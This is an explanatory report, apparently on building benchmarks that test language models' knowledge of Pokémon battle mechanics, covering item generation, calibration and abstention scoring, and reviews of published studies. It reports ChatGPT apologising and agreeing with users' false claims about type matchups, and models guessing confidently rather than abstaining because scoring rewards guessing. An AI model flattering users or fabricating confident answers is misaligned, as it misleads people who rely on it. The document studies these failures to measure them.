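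The package uses default values for any inputs the caller omits, so the question has to state them. For example, a player in Smogon's support thread reported using a Persian's Foul Play, a move whose damage depends on the target's Attack, against a Meloetta. The move removed 44.6% of the Meloetta's hit points, but the calculator had predicted at least 55.7%. Another player explained that the calculator applies some training to every stat by default, while this Meloetta probably had none in Attack. With that corrected, the predicted range was 42.6% to 50.6%.

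Next, the generator computes the answers by going through all 16 random values. Ideally it does this in two independent programs and sets aside any item on which they disagree. It should also save the intermediate values, which help show where a model went wrong.

The test then presents each item in several wordings. Bang and colleagues used ten phrasings when they asked models about invented names. A model that answers correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another has a less secure grasp of the subject than a single score would suggest. All phrasings of an item count as one item in the sample size.

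Items also need to cover a range of difficulty. For Wikipedia questions, Bang and colleagues sorted pages into ten groups by how central each page is in the site's network of links, a rough proxy for how often its content appears in training data. They drew 500 pages from each group. When they answered, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more errors on obscure pages, while the error rate of Llama 3.1 405B stayed fairly constant. An average over all pages would have hidden this difference. For Pokémon, a tester could group creatures by how often players choose them in online battles.

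An item's complexity, meaning the number of steps it takes, affects its difficulty separately from familiarity. An item about one type multiplier has one step. The worked case needs the base value and three multipliers, and harder items can add weather or a Life Orb. Five levels of familiarity and four levels of complexity make 20 groups, and the generator can produce the same number of items for each.

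Rare interactions should have their own group of questions. In the second generation, a Marowak can hold a Thick Club, which doubles its Attack, and use Swords Dance, which doubles it again. According to The Cave of Dragonflies, if its Attack was already at the maximum before these boosts, the game then treats it as 8, because the number no longer fits in the space available. Nobody could infer this from the general rules, so a question about it tests whether a model knows the game itself.

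Questions with different text can still be duplicates. In the worked case, a Special Attack of 149, 150 or 151 gives a base of 61, so three questions that look different share all 16 results. The generator should compare the calculations, not just the text, and keep only one of the three questions.

A larger problem is that many items depend on the same fact. A model that uses Flamethrower's old power of 95 will probably miss most Flamethrower items. Suppose ten items use each move and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so 10,000 items would carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Using more moves and fewer items per move improves precision more than generating another few thousand questions.

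Finally, the tester sets tolerances. Damage values are whole numbers, so they need none. With critical hits excluded, the chance of fainting from a single hit comes in steps of 6.25 percentage points, so a tolerance of one point lets a model round 43.75% to 44% without accepting any other possible value. A tolerance of ten points would be too wide, because it would accept the 50% that results from ignoring the rounding in the damage formula.

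### Tracing an error to its cause

A model may get the worked item wrong because it can't recall Flamethrower's power, or because it recalls every input correctly but makes a mistake in multiplication. To tell these apart, the generator adds recall items about the inputs, such as Flamethrower's power in Pokémon X, whether the move is physical or special, and how effective Fire is against Grass. Many computed items share the same inputs, so relatively few recall items are needed. PokeTools covers 1,025 creatures and 937 moves, so a few thousand recall items would cover much of what the computed items use.

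Mancoridis and colleagues found that models could define some concepts but not apply them, so correct recall does not guarantee correct use. The tester should also ask the computed item with different amounts of help. If a model succeeds only when the question supplies the power and the type multiplier, it was probably missing one of those facts. If it also needs the formula, it didn't know the formula well enough. If it fails with all of this help, it has trouble with the arithmetic or with following the rounding instructions.

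Often the wrong answer itself is a clue. In the worked case, several common mistakes lead to different figures:

| Answer | Mistake that produces it |
|---|---|
| 0% | Leaving out the same-type bonus or the double effectiveness |
| 25% | Leaving out the 2 added at the end of the base value |
| 46.1% | Including critical hits, at one in 24 |
| 50% | Not rounding at all, or rounding the random step to the nearest number |
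| 68.75% | Using the older power of 95 |

An answer of 50% is ambiguous because a model might also give it as a guess. To study rounding errors, a tester should choose hit points for which the mistaken figure is a less natural guess.

### Questions with no answer

To test abstention, the generator also has to produce unanswerable items.

One way is to withhold an input. If the worked item leaves out the Special Attack, the correct response is to say that the chance depends on it. The main flaw is that the missing number may not matter. A target with only 2 hit points left would faint whatever the attacker's Special Attack. The generator can screen out such cases by trying every legal value of the missing input and keeping the item only if the answer changes. Conventions are harder to screen for. If the question leaves out the level, an experienced player may reasonably assume 50, the usual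 level in official competitions, and a model that states this assumption and calculates correctly hasn't really failed.

The test designer must also decide which responses to accept. Bang and colleagues describe the FaithEval benchmark, in which some questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Its strict marking scheme accepts only one reply, such as "unknown", while a looser scheme also accepts replies with a similar meaning. The looser scheme is fairer for game items, since "it depends on the Special Attack" is more informative than "unknown".

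Another way is to invent a creature or a move, for example by asking how much damage Frostthrower does. No model can have memorised an answer about a move the tester has just made up. The main flaw is that a model may reject the name because it looks odd, rather than because the model knows the list of moves. In Bang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o treated 66% of names spliced together from real species and medicines as genuine, but only 19% of the businesses, events and products generated by three language models, including GPT-4o itself. The two sets also differ in subject, so the naming method may not explain the whole gap, but a gap that large means a tester should not rely on one style of invention.

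A model that refuses everything also scores well on invented names. The Gemma models in the same tests declined to discuss both invented and real medicines. The test should therefore pair each invented move with a real, obscure one. Pokémon fans also publish their own creatures, so a name missing from the official list may still appear in training data, and the question should specify the official games.

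The remaining method is to put a false claim in the question. For example, "Flamethrower's power doubles when its user is poisoned. What is its power then?" gives Flamethrower an effect that belongs to a different move, Facade. The best response is that Flamethrower has no such effect and its power stays at 90. The main flaw is that the question can also be read as a hypothetical, in which case 180 is correct. FaithEval includes passages that contradict common knowledge, and the model is supposed to answer from the passage. A model that consistently accepts what it reads would do well on those items and fail the Flamethrower one. Adding "in the actual game" to the question removes most of the ambiguity. The marking scheme also needs a separate category for replies that correct the question, because they are neither refusals nor ordinary answers.

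### What 10,000 items would cost

The following estimate assumes a test of 10,000 items, 2,000 of them unanswerable, with each item put to ten models in three wordings. It also assumes labour at $60 an hour, a model price of $15 per million tokens (the word fragments used for billing) and 2,000 tokens per response, including any reasoning. A program marks the numerical answers, and another model judges the replies to unanswerable items for 0.2 cents each.

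| Task | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the answers | Minutes on one computer | Under $1 |
| Writing the generator and the wordings | 80 hours | $4,800 |
| Investigating disagreements between programs | 40 hours | $2,400 |
| Checking 300 items in the game, 20 minutes each | 100 hours | $6,000 |
| Checking 600 of the judge's verdicts, 2 minutes each | 20 hours | $1,200 |
| Model responses | 300,000 | $9,000 |
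| Verdicts by the judge | 60,000 | $120 |

The total is about $23,500, or $2.35 per item. For Humanity's Last Exam, the prize pool alone came to $200 per question in the final set, though that exam covers a far wider range of subjects.

People's time makes up about 60% of the total cost, and 94% if the tester audits only one model. Most of that time goes into making sure the answers are right, because computing them costs almost nothing. Items about whole battles take far more computation than items about a single hit, but they could still be quick to compute in the older games, because the pkmn engine runs over 1,000 times faster than Showdown's simulator in the formats it supports.

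Checking the judge is worth the money. Bang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with humans on 94.8% of verdicts about invented names. At that rate, about 3,100 of 60,000 verdicts would be doubtful, enough to hide a small difference between two models. Some replies are hard for anyone to classify. For example, one Claude model's reply described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then added that this was all the model could confidently say.

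The estimate depends most on how long the models reason. At 20,000 tokens per response, the model calls would cost $90,000, more than everything else. A tester could reduce this by using one wording for most items and three for a random subset. Most of the labour is a one-off expense, because a second set of 10,000 items on the same mechanics could reuse the generator and most of the checks. The main cost of the second set would be the model calls.

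## How should confidence and abstention be scored?

Suppose a model answers ten questions about Pokémon's type chart and states its confidence each time. It is 90% confident in five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confident in the other five, two of which are right. Its accuracy is 60%, but accuracy doesn't measure whether its stated confidence was useful.

### Four measures

The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 article on weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

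Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers average 0.225.

Misreporting its confidence worsens a model's expected score. If the model assigns probability q to its answer being right but reports p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

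Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The tester sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

In the example, this is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Ravikumar (2026) warns in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that the result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 10 answers at 90% confidence and 10 at 50%, and gets 7 right in each group. With a separate bin for each group, its ECE is 0.20. With one bin for all 20 answers, its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its ECE is 0.

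AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence figure would leave the AUROC unchanged, because only their order matters.

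The curve of accuracy against coverage shows what a user would gain by ignoring the less confident answers. For each cutoff c, the tester keeps the answers with confidence of at least c:

Coverage(c) = answers kept / n

Accuracy(c) = right answers kept / answers kept

A cutoff of 90% gives 80% accuracy at 50% coverage. Lowering it to 60% keeps everything, and accuracy falls to 60%.

### Answering "neutral" every time

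The current type chart has 18 attacking types and 18 defending types, which make 324 pairs. The attack does double damage in 51 of them, half damage in 61 and none in 8. The remaining 204 pairs, or 63%, are neutral, with a damage factor of 1.

A model with no information about individual types could answer "neutral" to all 324 questions at 63% confidence. It would be right 63% of the time, so its calibration would be perfect. But its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC would be 0.5 and raising the confidence cutoff would never improve its accuracy. Its Brier score would be 0.63 × 0.37² + 0.37 × 0.63², or about 0.233.

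A model that knows the entire chart but reports only 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10, which is worse than the guesser's 0, but a Brier score of 0.01. Ranking the two by calibration would therefore favor the guesser, which has learned nothing about types.

The Brier score avoids this mistake because it combines calibration with discrimination. When all answers in a bin have the same confidence, it splits into three parts:

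Brier = squared calibration gap − spread of accuracy between bins + A(1 − A)

A is overall accuracy, and the first two parts are averages weighted by bin size. For the ten answers at the start, the three parts are 0.025, 0.04 and 0.24. For the guesser, the first two are zero and the third is 0.233. The parts are worth reporting separately because a mediocre Brier score can come from bad calibration or from hard questions.

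A tester could also draw equal numbers of items from the four outcomes, which would cut the guesser's accuracy to 25%. Its 63% confidence would then look far too high, although it is correct for the real chart. A tester who balances the outcomes therefore needs to report the mix.

Differences in coverage, the share of items a model answers, cause a similar problem. A model that answers only when its confidence is high will tend to look better calibrated, because the doubtful cases are left out of the calculation. Ravikumar therefore holds that calibration figures for different models are strictly comparable only at the same coverage. The easiest way to equalize coverage is to ask each model for an answer and a confidence figure on every item, including those it would otherwise skip.

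### A penalty for wrong answers

None of these measures settles when a model should decline to answer. That depends on how bad a wrong answer is, and a scoring rule can make the cost explicit. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score:

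p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75, and 4 at t = 0.8. At t = 0.8, the guesser that always answers "neutral" would lose about 0.85 points per item, so it would score higher by abstaining.

The same rule can also be written so that a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores t. The scores differ, but the best decision on every item and the ranking of models stay the same.

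Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 items. The bold one answers every item, getting 78 right and 22 wrong. The cautious one answers 60, getting 57 right and 3 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −10 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −120 | 30 |

At t = 0.8 the bold model scores below 0, so it does worse than a model that abstains on everything. It outscores the model that attempts only 60 items when t is below 0.525. If the two models give the same answers to those 60 items, the bold one is right on 21 of its 40 extra items, or 52.5%, so answering them raises its score only when t is below that level.

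The same reversal happens with real results. Ravikumar rescored published figures for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, using penalties of 1 and 2 for wrong answers. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy but came sixth with a penalty of 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet came first, with 5.7% of the questions right, 19.3% wrong and the rest unattempted.

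All eight models scored below zero at both penalties, so the ranking mostly reflected how rarely they answered. A penalty score should be reported with the coverage and the share of correct answers, and Ravikumar recommends publishing the score for a range of thresholds instead of choosing one.

If a test includes unanswerable questions about invented moves, "I don't know" should score 0 whether the move is real or invented. "There is no such move" is a claim about the game, so it should score 1 if the move is invented and receive the full penalty if it is real. Without that penalty, a model could gain points by denying that obscure moves exist.

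### Does ordinary marking reward guessing?

Most tests use t = 0. They deduct nothing for a wrong answer, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason hallucinations persist. In its hypothetical example, a model that always guesses outscores a similar model that admits when it is unsure, under ordinary marking. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers compare models and training methods by such scores, so they end up selecting for guessing.

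*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, published in Nature) compares two models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it does not prove that benchmarks cause the guessing. Ravikumar, who also wants benchmarks to change, raises the main objection that several companies have improved abstention through honesty training while the main benchmarks still marked abstention as failure. GPT-5-mini fits this pattern. Ravikumar replies that the improvement is incomplete, citing a study in which reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. That average covers only two pairs of models.

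Models also make errors for a second reason, which no marking scheme can remove. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that after its first stage of training a model will get some facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues identify both missing knowledge and rewarded guessing as causes but do not separate them by experiment. How much benchmarks contribute to the errors is therefore unknown. This hardly matters for a new test, because penalising errors takes no extra work and removes the incentive to guess, however large that contribution is.

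### Telling models the rule

If models guess because of how they are scored, stating a different scoring rule in the question should change their behaviour. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

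Smaller open models barely responded to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. On half of the questions, Moon varied both the stated threshold and the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that to 91%.

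With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although a stricter threshold should have increased it. Abstention had little room to rise in that condition, but without the line it had plenty of room and still fell by 5.5 points. Some checkpoints also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which makes no sense if the model's estimate of its own chances stays the same. In the worst checkpoint, this happened on 40% of items.

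To test whether the models were following the rule but misjudging their chances, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold changed their abstention on real questions by less than 4 points.

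Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, made stated payoffs more effective by combining them with other instructions. Their prompt set the payoffs at 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. They also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they had the model give its best guess, to check whether it had been right to abstain.

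On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the prompt reduced GPT-5 mini's coverage from 97% to 56%. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's coverage fell from nearly 100% to 71%, and its error rate from 44% to 32%.

GPT-5 mini, however, did not use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have raised its confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 99.4%, but the error rate among its answers went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 did reduce the error rate, to 28.5%. With that reward, abstaining always scores higher than answering, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

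*Good Memory Has ECC* (Berman and Deng, 2026) used questions with exact answers, as a game test would. It showed nine families of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, a long stream of numbers or video frames and asked whether a short sequence had appeared in it. One version of the prompt set the score at 3 points for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the other set it at 1 and −4. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above 25% under the first rule and above 80% under the second. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so a model that maximizes its expected score would never abstain under the first rule but often would under the second.

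Coverage hardly changed between the two scoring rules, and many models abstained more under the generous one. The questions they stopped answering under the harsh rule were mostly ones they had previously got wrong, so their abstentions partly matched their weaknesses. Many still scored below zero.

The frontier models in the Nature study adjusted in the right direction, so Moon's result does not extend to them. But across all four studies, a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model's abstentions depend on the risks. To test whether a model follows a rule, a tester has to change only the number in the prompt.

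The alternative is to collect an answer and a confidence figure for every item and apply the threshold afterwards. For GPT-5 mini, keeping only the most confident answers gave an error rate of 32%, compared with 36% for the full I-CALM prompt at the same coverage, but the prompt did better for the other two models. Moon used items with known answers to convert a confidence signal into probabilities, and then answered only when the probability was above the threshold. Coverage became 46%, 17% and 4% at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, whereas it had stayed between 7% and 9% when the models decided whether to answer. The score clearly improved at 0.5 but not at 0.75. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the result at 0.75 was worse than abstaining on every item.

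A game test can avoid that failure within its own domain. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set a cutoff that guarantees a minimum rate of correct answers, provided that new questions come from the same distribution as those used to set it. A tester with a generator can easily meet this condition by producing as many extra items as needed.

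### Where the confidence figure comes from

A tester can ask a model how confident it is. This works with every model, including closed ones, whose internals companies don't release. But stated confidence is often too high, and it varies with the prompt. GPT-5 mini's ECE on PopQA was 0.17 when Zong and colleagues asked for confidence alone and 0.10 when they used the full prompt.

Token probabilities avoid relying on what the model reports about itself. A language model assigns a probability to each token it produces, and the geometric mean of these probabilities gives one figure for the whole answer:

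Confidence = exp((1/N) × Σ log P(token i))

Xu and colleagues measure uncertainty by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability of the answer's N tokens. Token probabilities can be used with a closed model only if the company reveals them, and Zong and colleagues could not use them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3 8B, token probabilities had a lower ECE than stated confidence (0.44 against 0.53) but were worse at selecting correct answers. At the same coverage, 61% of the answers selected by token probabilities were wrong, compared with 57% for stated confidence. Both error rates are high, and a comparison based on ECE alone would have favoured token probabilities even though they were less useful for selecting answers.

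Moon's confidence signal is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is true, so it also needs token probabilities. Without the conversion step, applying a threshold of 0.75 to this signal scored lower than always abstaining.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure the share of replies that give the most common answer. If a model answers the Flamethrower item with 43.75% in seven of ten replies, 50% in two and 68.75% in one, its agreement is 70%. With free text, the tester has to recognise when different sentences mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure uncertainty over meanings for this purpose. Game items with numerical answers mostly avoid the problem.

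Checking whether a model's answers agree also works with closed models. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When GPT-5 wasn't told the scoring rule, this method lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42% but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28, with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer.

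| Measure | Works with closed models? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Yes | Often too high, and changes with the prompt |
| Token probabilities | Only if the company reveals them | Can rank answers poorly |
| Agreement over repeated samples | Yes | High cost, and misses errors the model makes every time |

Agreement among repeated samples can miss consistent errors, which matters a good deal for games. For example, a model that has learned Flamethrower's old power of 95 may answer 68.75% ten times out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong, and this one isn't arbitrary. Sampling each question ten times would also raise the estimated cost of model responses from $9,000 to $90,000. A reasonable compromise is to ask the model to state its confidence on every item and to take repeated samples only on a random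 subset.

### What exact answers add

Faulty items made GPT-5.2 look more overconfident than it was on Humanity's Last Exam, and even a small share of them limits how precisely testers can measure calibration. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. If the key is wrong on that share of items, a model that reports 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time will appear to be right on only about 93%, and a tester will record a false calibration error of 6 points. With an exact key, a tester could easily tell whether answers given at 99% confidence were right 99% of the time or only 97%, because 1,000 answers would include about 10 errors in the first case and about 30 in the second.

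Simulators help even more with questions about chance because they provide the probability itself. In most forecasting, a tester sees only whether each event happened and has to average over many events. If a model puts the probability that the target faints at 50% and the true figure is 43.75%, a tester with a simulator knows immediately that the error is 6.25 percentage points. Detecting the same error only from whether the target fainted would take about 500 simulated attacks.

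Even with an exact answer key, a grader must still decide whether a reply is an abstention. When Moon replaced a language-model grader with a fixed program, some comparisons between the models' decisions and their confidence changed substantially. On a random sample of 240 replies, the language-model grader agreed with human labels 97% of the time and the program 84%. Many replies left the question unanswered without containing a recognised phrase such as "I don't know". Requiring a fixed phrase makes marking easier, but adding such an instruction can more than quadruple the abstention rate, as Moon found.

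### How many items does a test need?

Suppose one model is right on 60% of items and another on 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each model needs about this many independent items:

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The two accuracies are a and b, and the answer is about 1,470. For accuracies of 80% and 85%, it is about 900. A difference of 2 points, from 60% to 62%, needs more than 9,000.

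Giving both models the same items helps, because only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. If these make up 15% of the test, a test of about 470 items is enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy.

The required number of items rises again when items share facts. With the correction factor of 5.5 from the earlier example, 1,470 becomes about 8,100. The test described earlier has 8,000 answerable items, which is barely enough if the tester ignores the pairing. Measuring accuracy on answered items requires still more items when coverage is low, because a model that answers a fifth of the questions supplies only a fifth of the data.

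It takes roughly 500 independent answers at 80% confidence to show that a model is right only 75% of the time at that level. Chance alone also pushes expected calibration error (ECE) above zero. A perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.03 with 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.01 with 10,000. Testers can find the right baseline by simulating a perfectly calibrated model.

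The type chart is a rare case where sampling is unnecessary, because a tester can ask about all 324 pairs. A 5-point difference in accuracy then means that one model got about 16 more pairs right than the other. The only remaining randomness is in the models' replies, and running the test a few times will show how large it is.

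## What do models know about video game mechanics?

Cabello and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions about Pokémon and checked its replies by hand against Bulbapedia. They used the version dated 15 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Most later studies had models play Pokémon instead of answering questions about it, which makes it harder to say what current models know.

### ChatGPT in 2022

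The audit had three stages. The researchers first asked ChatGPT general questions, such as which types exist. They then described battles and asked it to predict the winner and explain why. Finally, they invented creatures and put them into battles too. They sometimes gave ChatGPT a correct hint and sometimes a false one.

ChatGPT listed all 18 Pokémon types correctly. The researchers then insisted that there was a nineteenth, suggesting Rubber, Plastic, Sound, Space and Time, and ChatGPT rejected all five. But when they told it, falsely, that Water is weak against Fire, it apologised and agreed. It also accepted the false claims that Fire is weak against Grass, Grass against Water, and Electric against Water. It had described some of these relations correctly earlier, so its agreement does not prove that it lacked the facts.

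ChatGPT did not accept every correction, and its willingness to back down evidently had little to do with who was right. In a later battle, it claimed that Water is strong against Electric. When the researchers correctly replied that Water is weak against Electric, it told them they were wrong.

For the battles, the paper reports these results:

| What varied | Battles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Types | 6 | 83.3% |
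| Levels | 6 | 100% |
| Weather | 7 | 85.7% |
| Status, such as sleep or poison | 6 | 100% |

The groups add up to 25 battles, although the total stated in the text is 24. The percentages imply 23 correct predictions out of 25, or 92%. With so few battles, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 75% to 98%.

The order of the questions also mattered. Harsh sunlight strengthens Fire moves and weakens Water moves, but in one conversation ChatGPT said it would not significantly affect a battle between a Fire creature and a Water creature. When the researchers asked it to list weather conditions and their effects before asking about the same battle, it answered correctly. ChatGPT could recall the rule but hadn't applied it unprompted, so a tester who asked only about the battle would have wrongly concluded that it didn't know the rule.

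The invented creatures were BatteryPack, an Electric type, and MuddyRock, a Ground type. ChatGPT correctly predicted that BatteryPack would beat the Water creature Squirtle and lose to MuddyRock. This is limited evidence of learning, because the researchers had stated each creature's type and both outcomes followed from the ordinary type chart. When they added rain to the Squirtle battle, ChatGPT reversed the relation between Water and Electric and picked the wrong winner.

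### What a simulator would have caught

One of the six level battles set a level 5 Charmander with Flamethrower against a level 1 Squirtle with Water Gun. ChatGPT favoured Squirtle and argued that its low level would make it less vulnerable. The reported score of 100% counts this answer as correct, but under the damage formula Charmander is certain to win. If both creatures are untrained and have the lowest possible inborn stats, Flamethrower does 9 to 11 damage and Squirtle has 11 hit points, so two attacks are always enough. Charmander is faster, so Squirtle attacks once at most. That attack does 2 damage, or occasionally 6, and even a critical hit would not knock out Charmander, which has 18 hit points.

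In another battle, with Charmander at level 10 and Squirtle at level 5, ChatGPT said either could win. The same calculation shows that Charmander is again certain to win. If both answers count as wrong, accuracy on levels falls from 100% to 67%.

Three of the six status battles could not happen, because each has a creature that is asleep and also poisoned or burned. A creature can have at most one lasting status condition, a rule that Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) apply when they count the possible states of a battle in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, a report on a competition for Pokémon-playing programs. A simulator that enforced this rule would have rejected these battles. The best reply would have been to point out the problem, but ChatGPT predicted a winner and got credit for it.

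The researchers also gave Bulbasaur a move called Leaf Cutter in 5 of the 25 battles. The English-language games have no such move. The researchers probably meant Razor Leaf, a Grass move whose Japanese name literally means "Leaf Cutter". ChatGPT called Leaf Cutter a "relatively strong Grass-type attack" and did not question the name in any of the printed replies. Checking every name against the official move list would have caught this before the test.

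A model can pick the right winner for the wrong reasons. In one status battle, Pikachu used the Steel move Iron Tail on a paralysed Squirtle. ChatGPT called the move neutral against Water and, in the next sentence, super effective. Both claims are wrong, because Steel moves do half damage to Water creatures. ChatGPT still picked Pikachu, and the battle belongs to a group with 100% accuracy. Guessing between two fighters is right half the time, so a question about the damage would have been a much better test of what the model knows.

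### All 324 pairs of types

Hu, Huang and Liu (2024), in *POKÉLLMON*, tested the whole type chart. They asked three models whether an attack of each type does double, standard, half or no damage to a creature of each type, with the four answers labelled A to D. Their tables show how often each model gave each answer, so the scores can be recounted:

| Model | Correct out of 324 | Accuracy | Correct on the 120 non-neutral pairs | Most common answer |
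|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 262 | 80.9% | 77 | Standard, 217 times |
| Always answering "neutral" | 204 | 63.0% | 0 | Standard, 324 times |
| LLaMA-2 | 184 | 56.8% | 5 | Standard, 278 times |
| GPT-3.5 | 64 | 19.8% | 58 | Half, 298 times |

The paper reports 84.0% accuracy for GPT-4, which would require 272 correct answers, but its table shows 262. The difference doesn't change the ranking, and GPT-4 is the only one of the three models that did better than always guessing the same answer.

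LLaMA-2 showed no usable knowledge of the chart. Its "double damage" answers were right 5 times out of 46 (11%), although that answer is correct for 16% of all pairs. GPT-3.5's result is harder to interpret. It chose option C, half damage, for 92% of the pairs, including most of those where the attack does double damage. Yet ChatGPT, from the same family of models, had correctly described several type relations in conversation with Cabello and colleagues. GPT-3.5 may have been biased toward option C, or it may have misunderstood the task. Repeating the questions with the options reordered would help distinguish these explanations from a lack of knowledge.

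When GPT-4 was wrong, it tended to answer "standard damage". It identified all 8 pairs with no damage and 37 of the 51 with double damage, but only 32 of the 61 with half damage, and it called 24 of the other 29 standard. It was right 37 of the 40 times it answered "double damage", but only 32 of the 54 times it answered "half damage". Without a confidence figure for each answer, it is unclear whether GPT-4 was less confident in its "half damage" answers.

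### Does supplying the facts help a model win?

Hu and colleagues also had the models fight a rule-based bot on Pokémon Showdown. GPT-4 won 26% of its battles, while human players beat the same bot 60% of the time. Describing the results of its previous moves to GPT-4 raised its win rate to 36%. The researchers then added two kinds of information to the description of each turn, over 100 battles per version:

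| Information added | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Effects of moves and abilities | 40% |
| Type strengths and weaknesses | 55% |
| Both | 58% |

The gain of 19 percentage points from type information is unlikely to be due to chance, although its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 5 to 33 points. The 4-point gain from move and ability effects could easily be due to chance.

Type information helped a lot even though GPT-4 already knew 81% of the chart. Hu and colleagues point out that a player has to compare many types at once, across both teams and all the available moves. If errors were independent, a model that is right on 81% of pairs would get five comparisons all correct only 35% of the time. Many creatures also have two types, which the test of 324 pairs didn't cover.

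However, the added text both supplied facts that GPT-4 lacked and saved it from having to recall the facts it did know. Giving GPT-4 the complete type chart and leaving it to find the relevant entries would have separated these two effects. The paper's example of the added text also wrongly describes Charizard as weak to Fire moves, which actually do half damage to it. This mistake may be in the paper and not in the prompts, but using a program to generate the text from the chart would remove the doubt.

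A damage calculator made much less difference to a 2026 model. *Porimon* (Zhuo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with reasoning turned off. The basic version already received type relations and move descriptions. The fuller version also received details of abilities and held items, and the exact damage range of each available move from Smogon's calculator.

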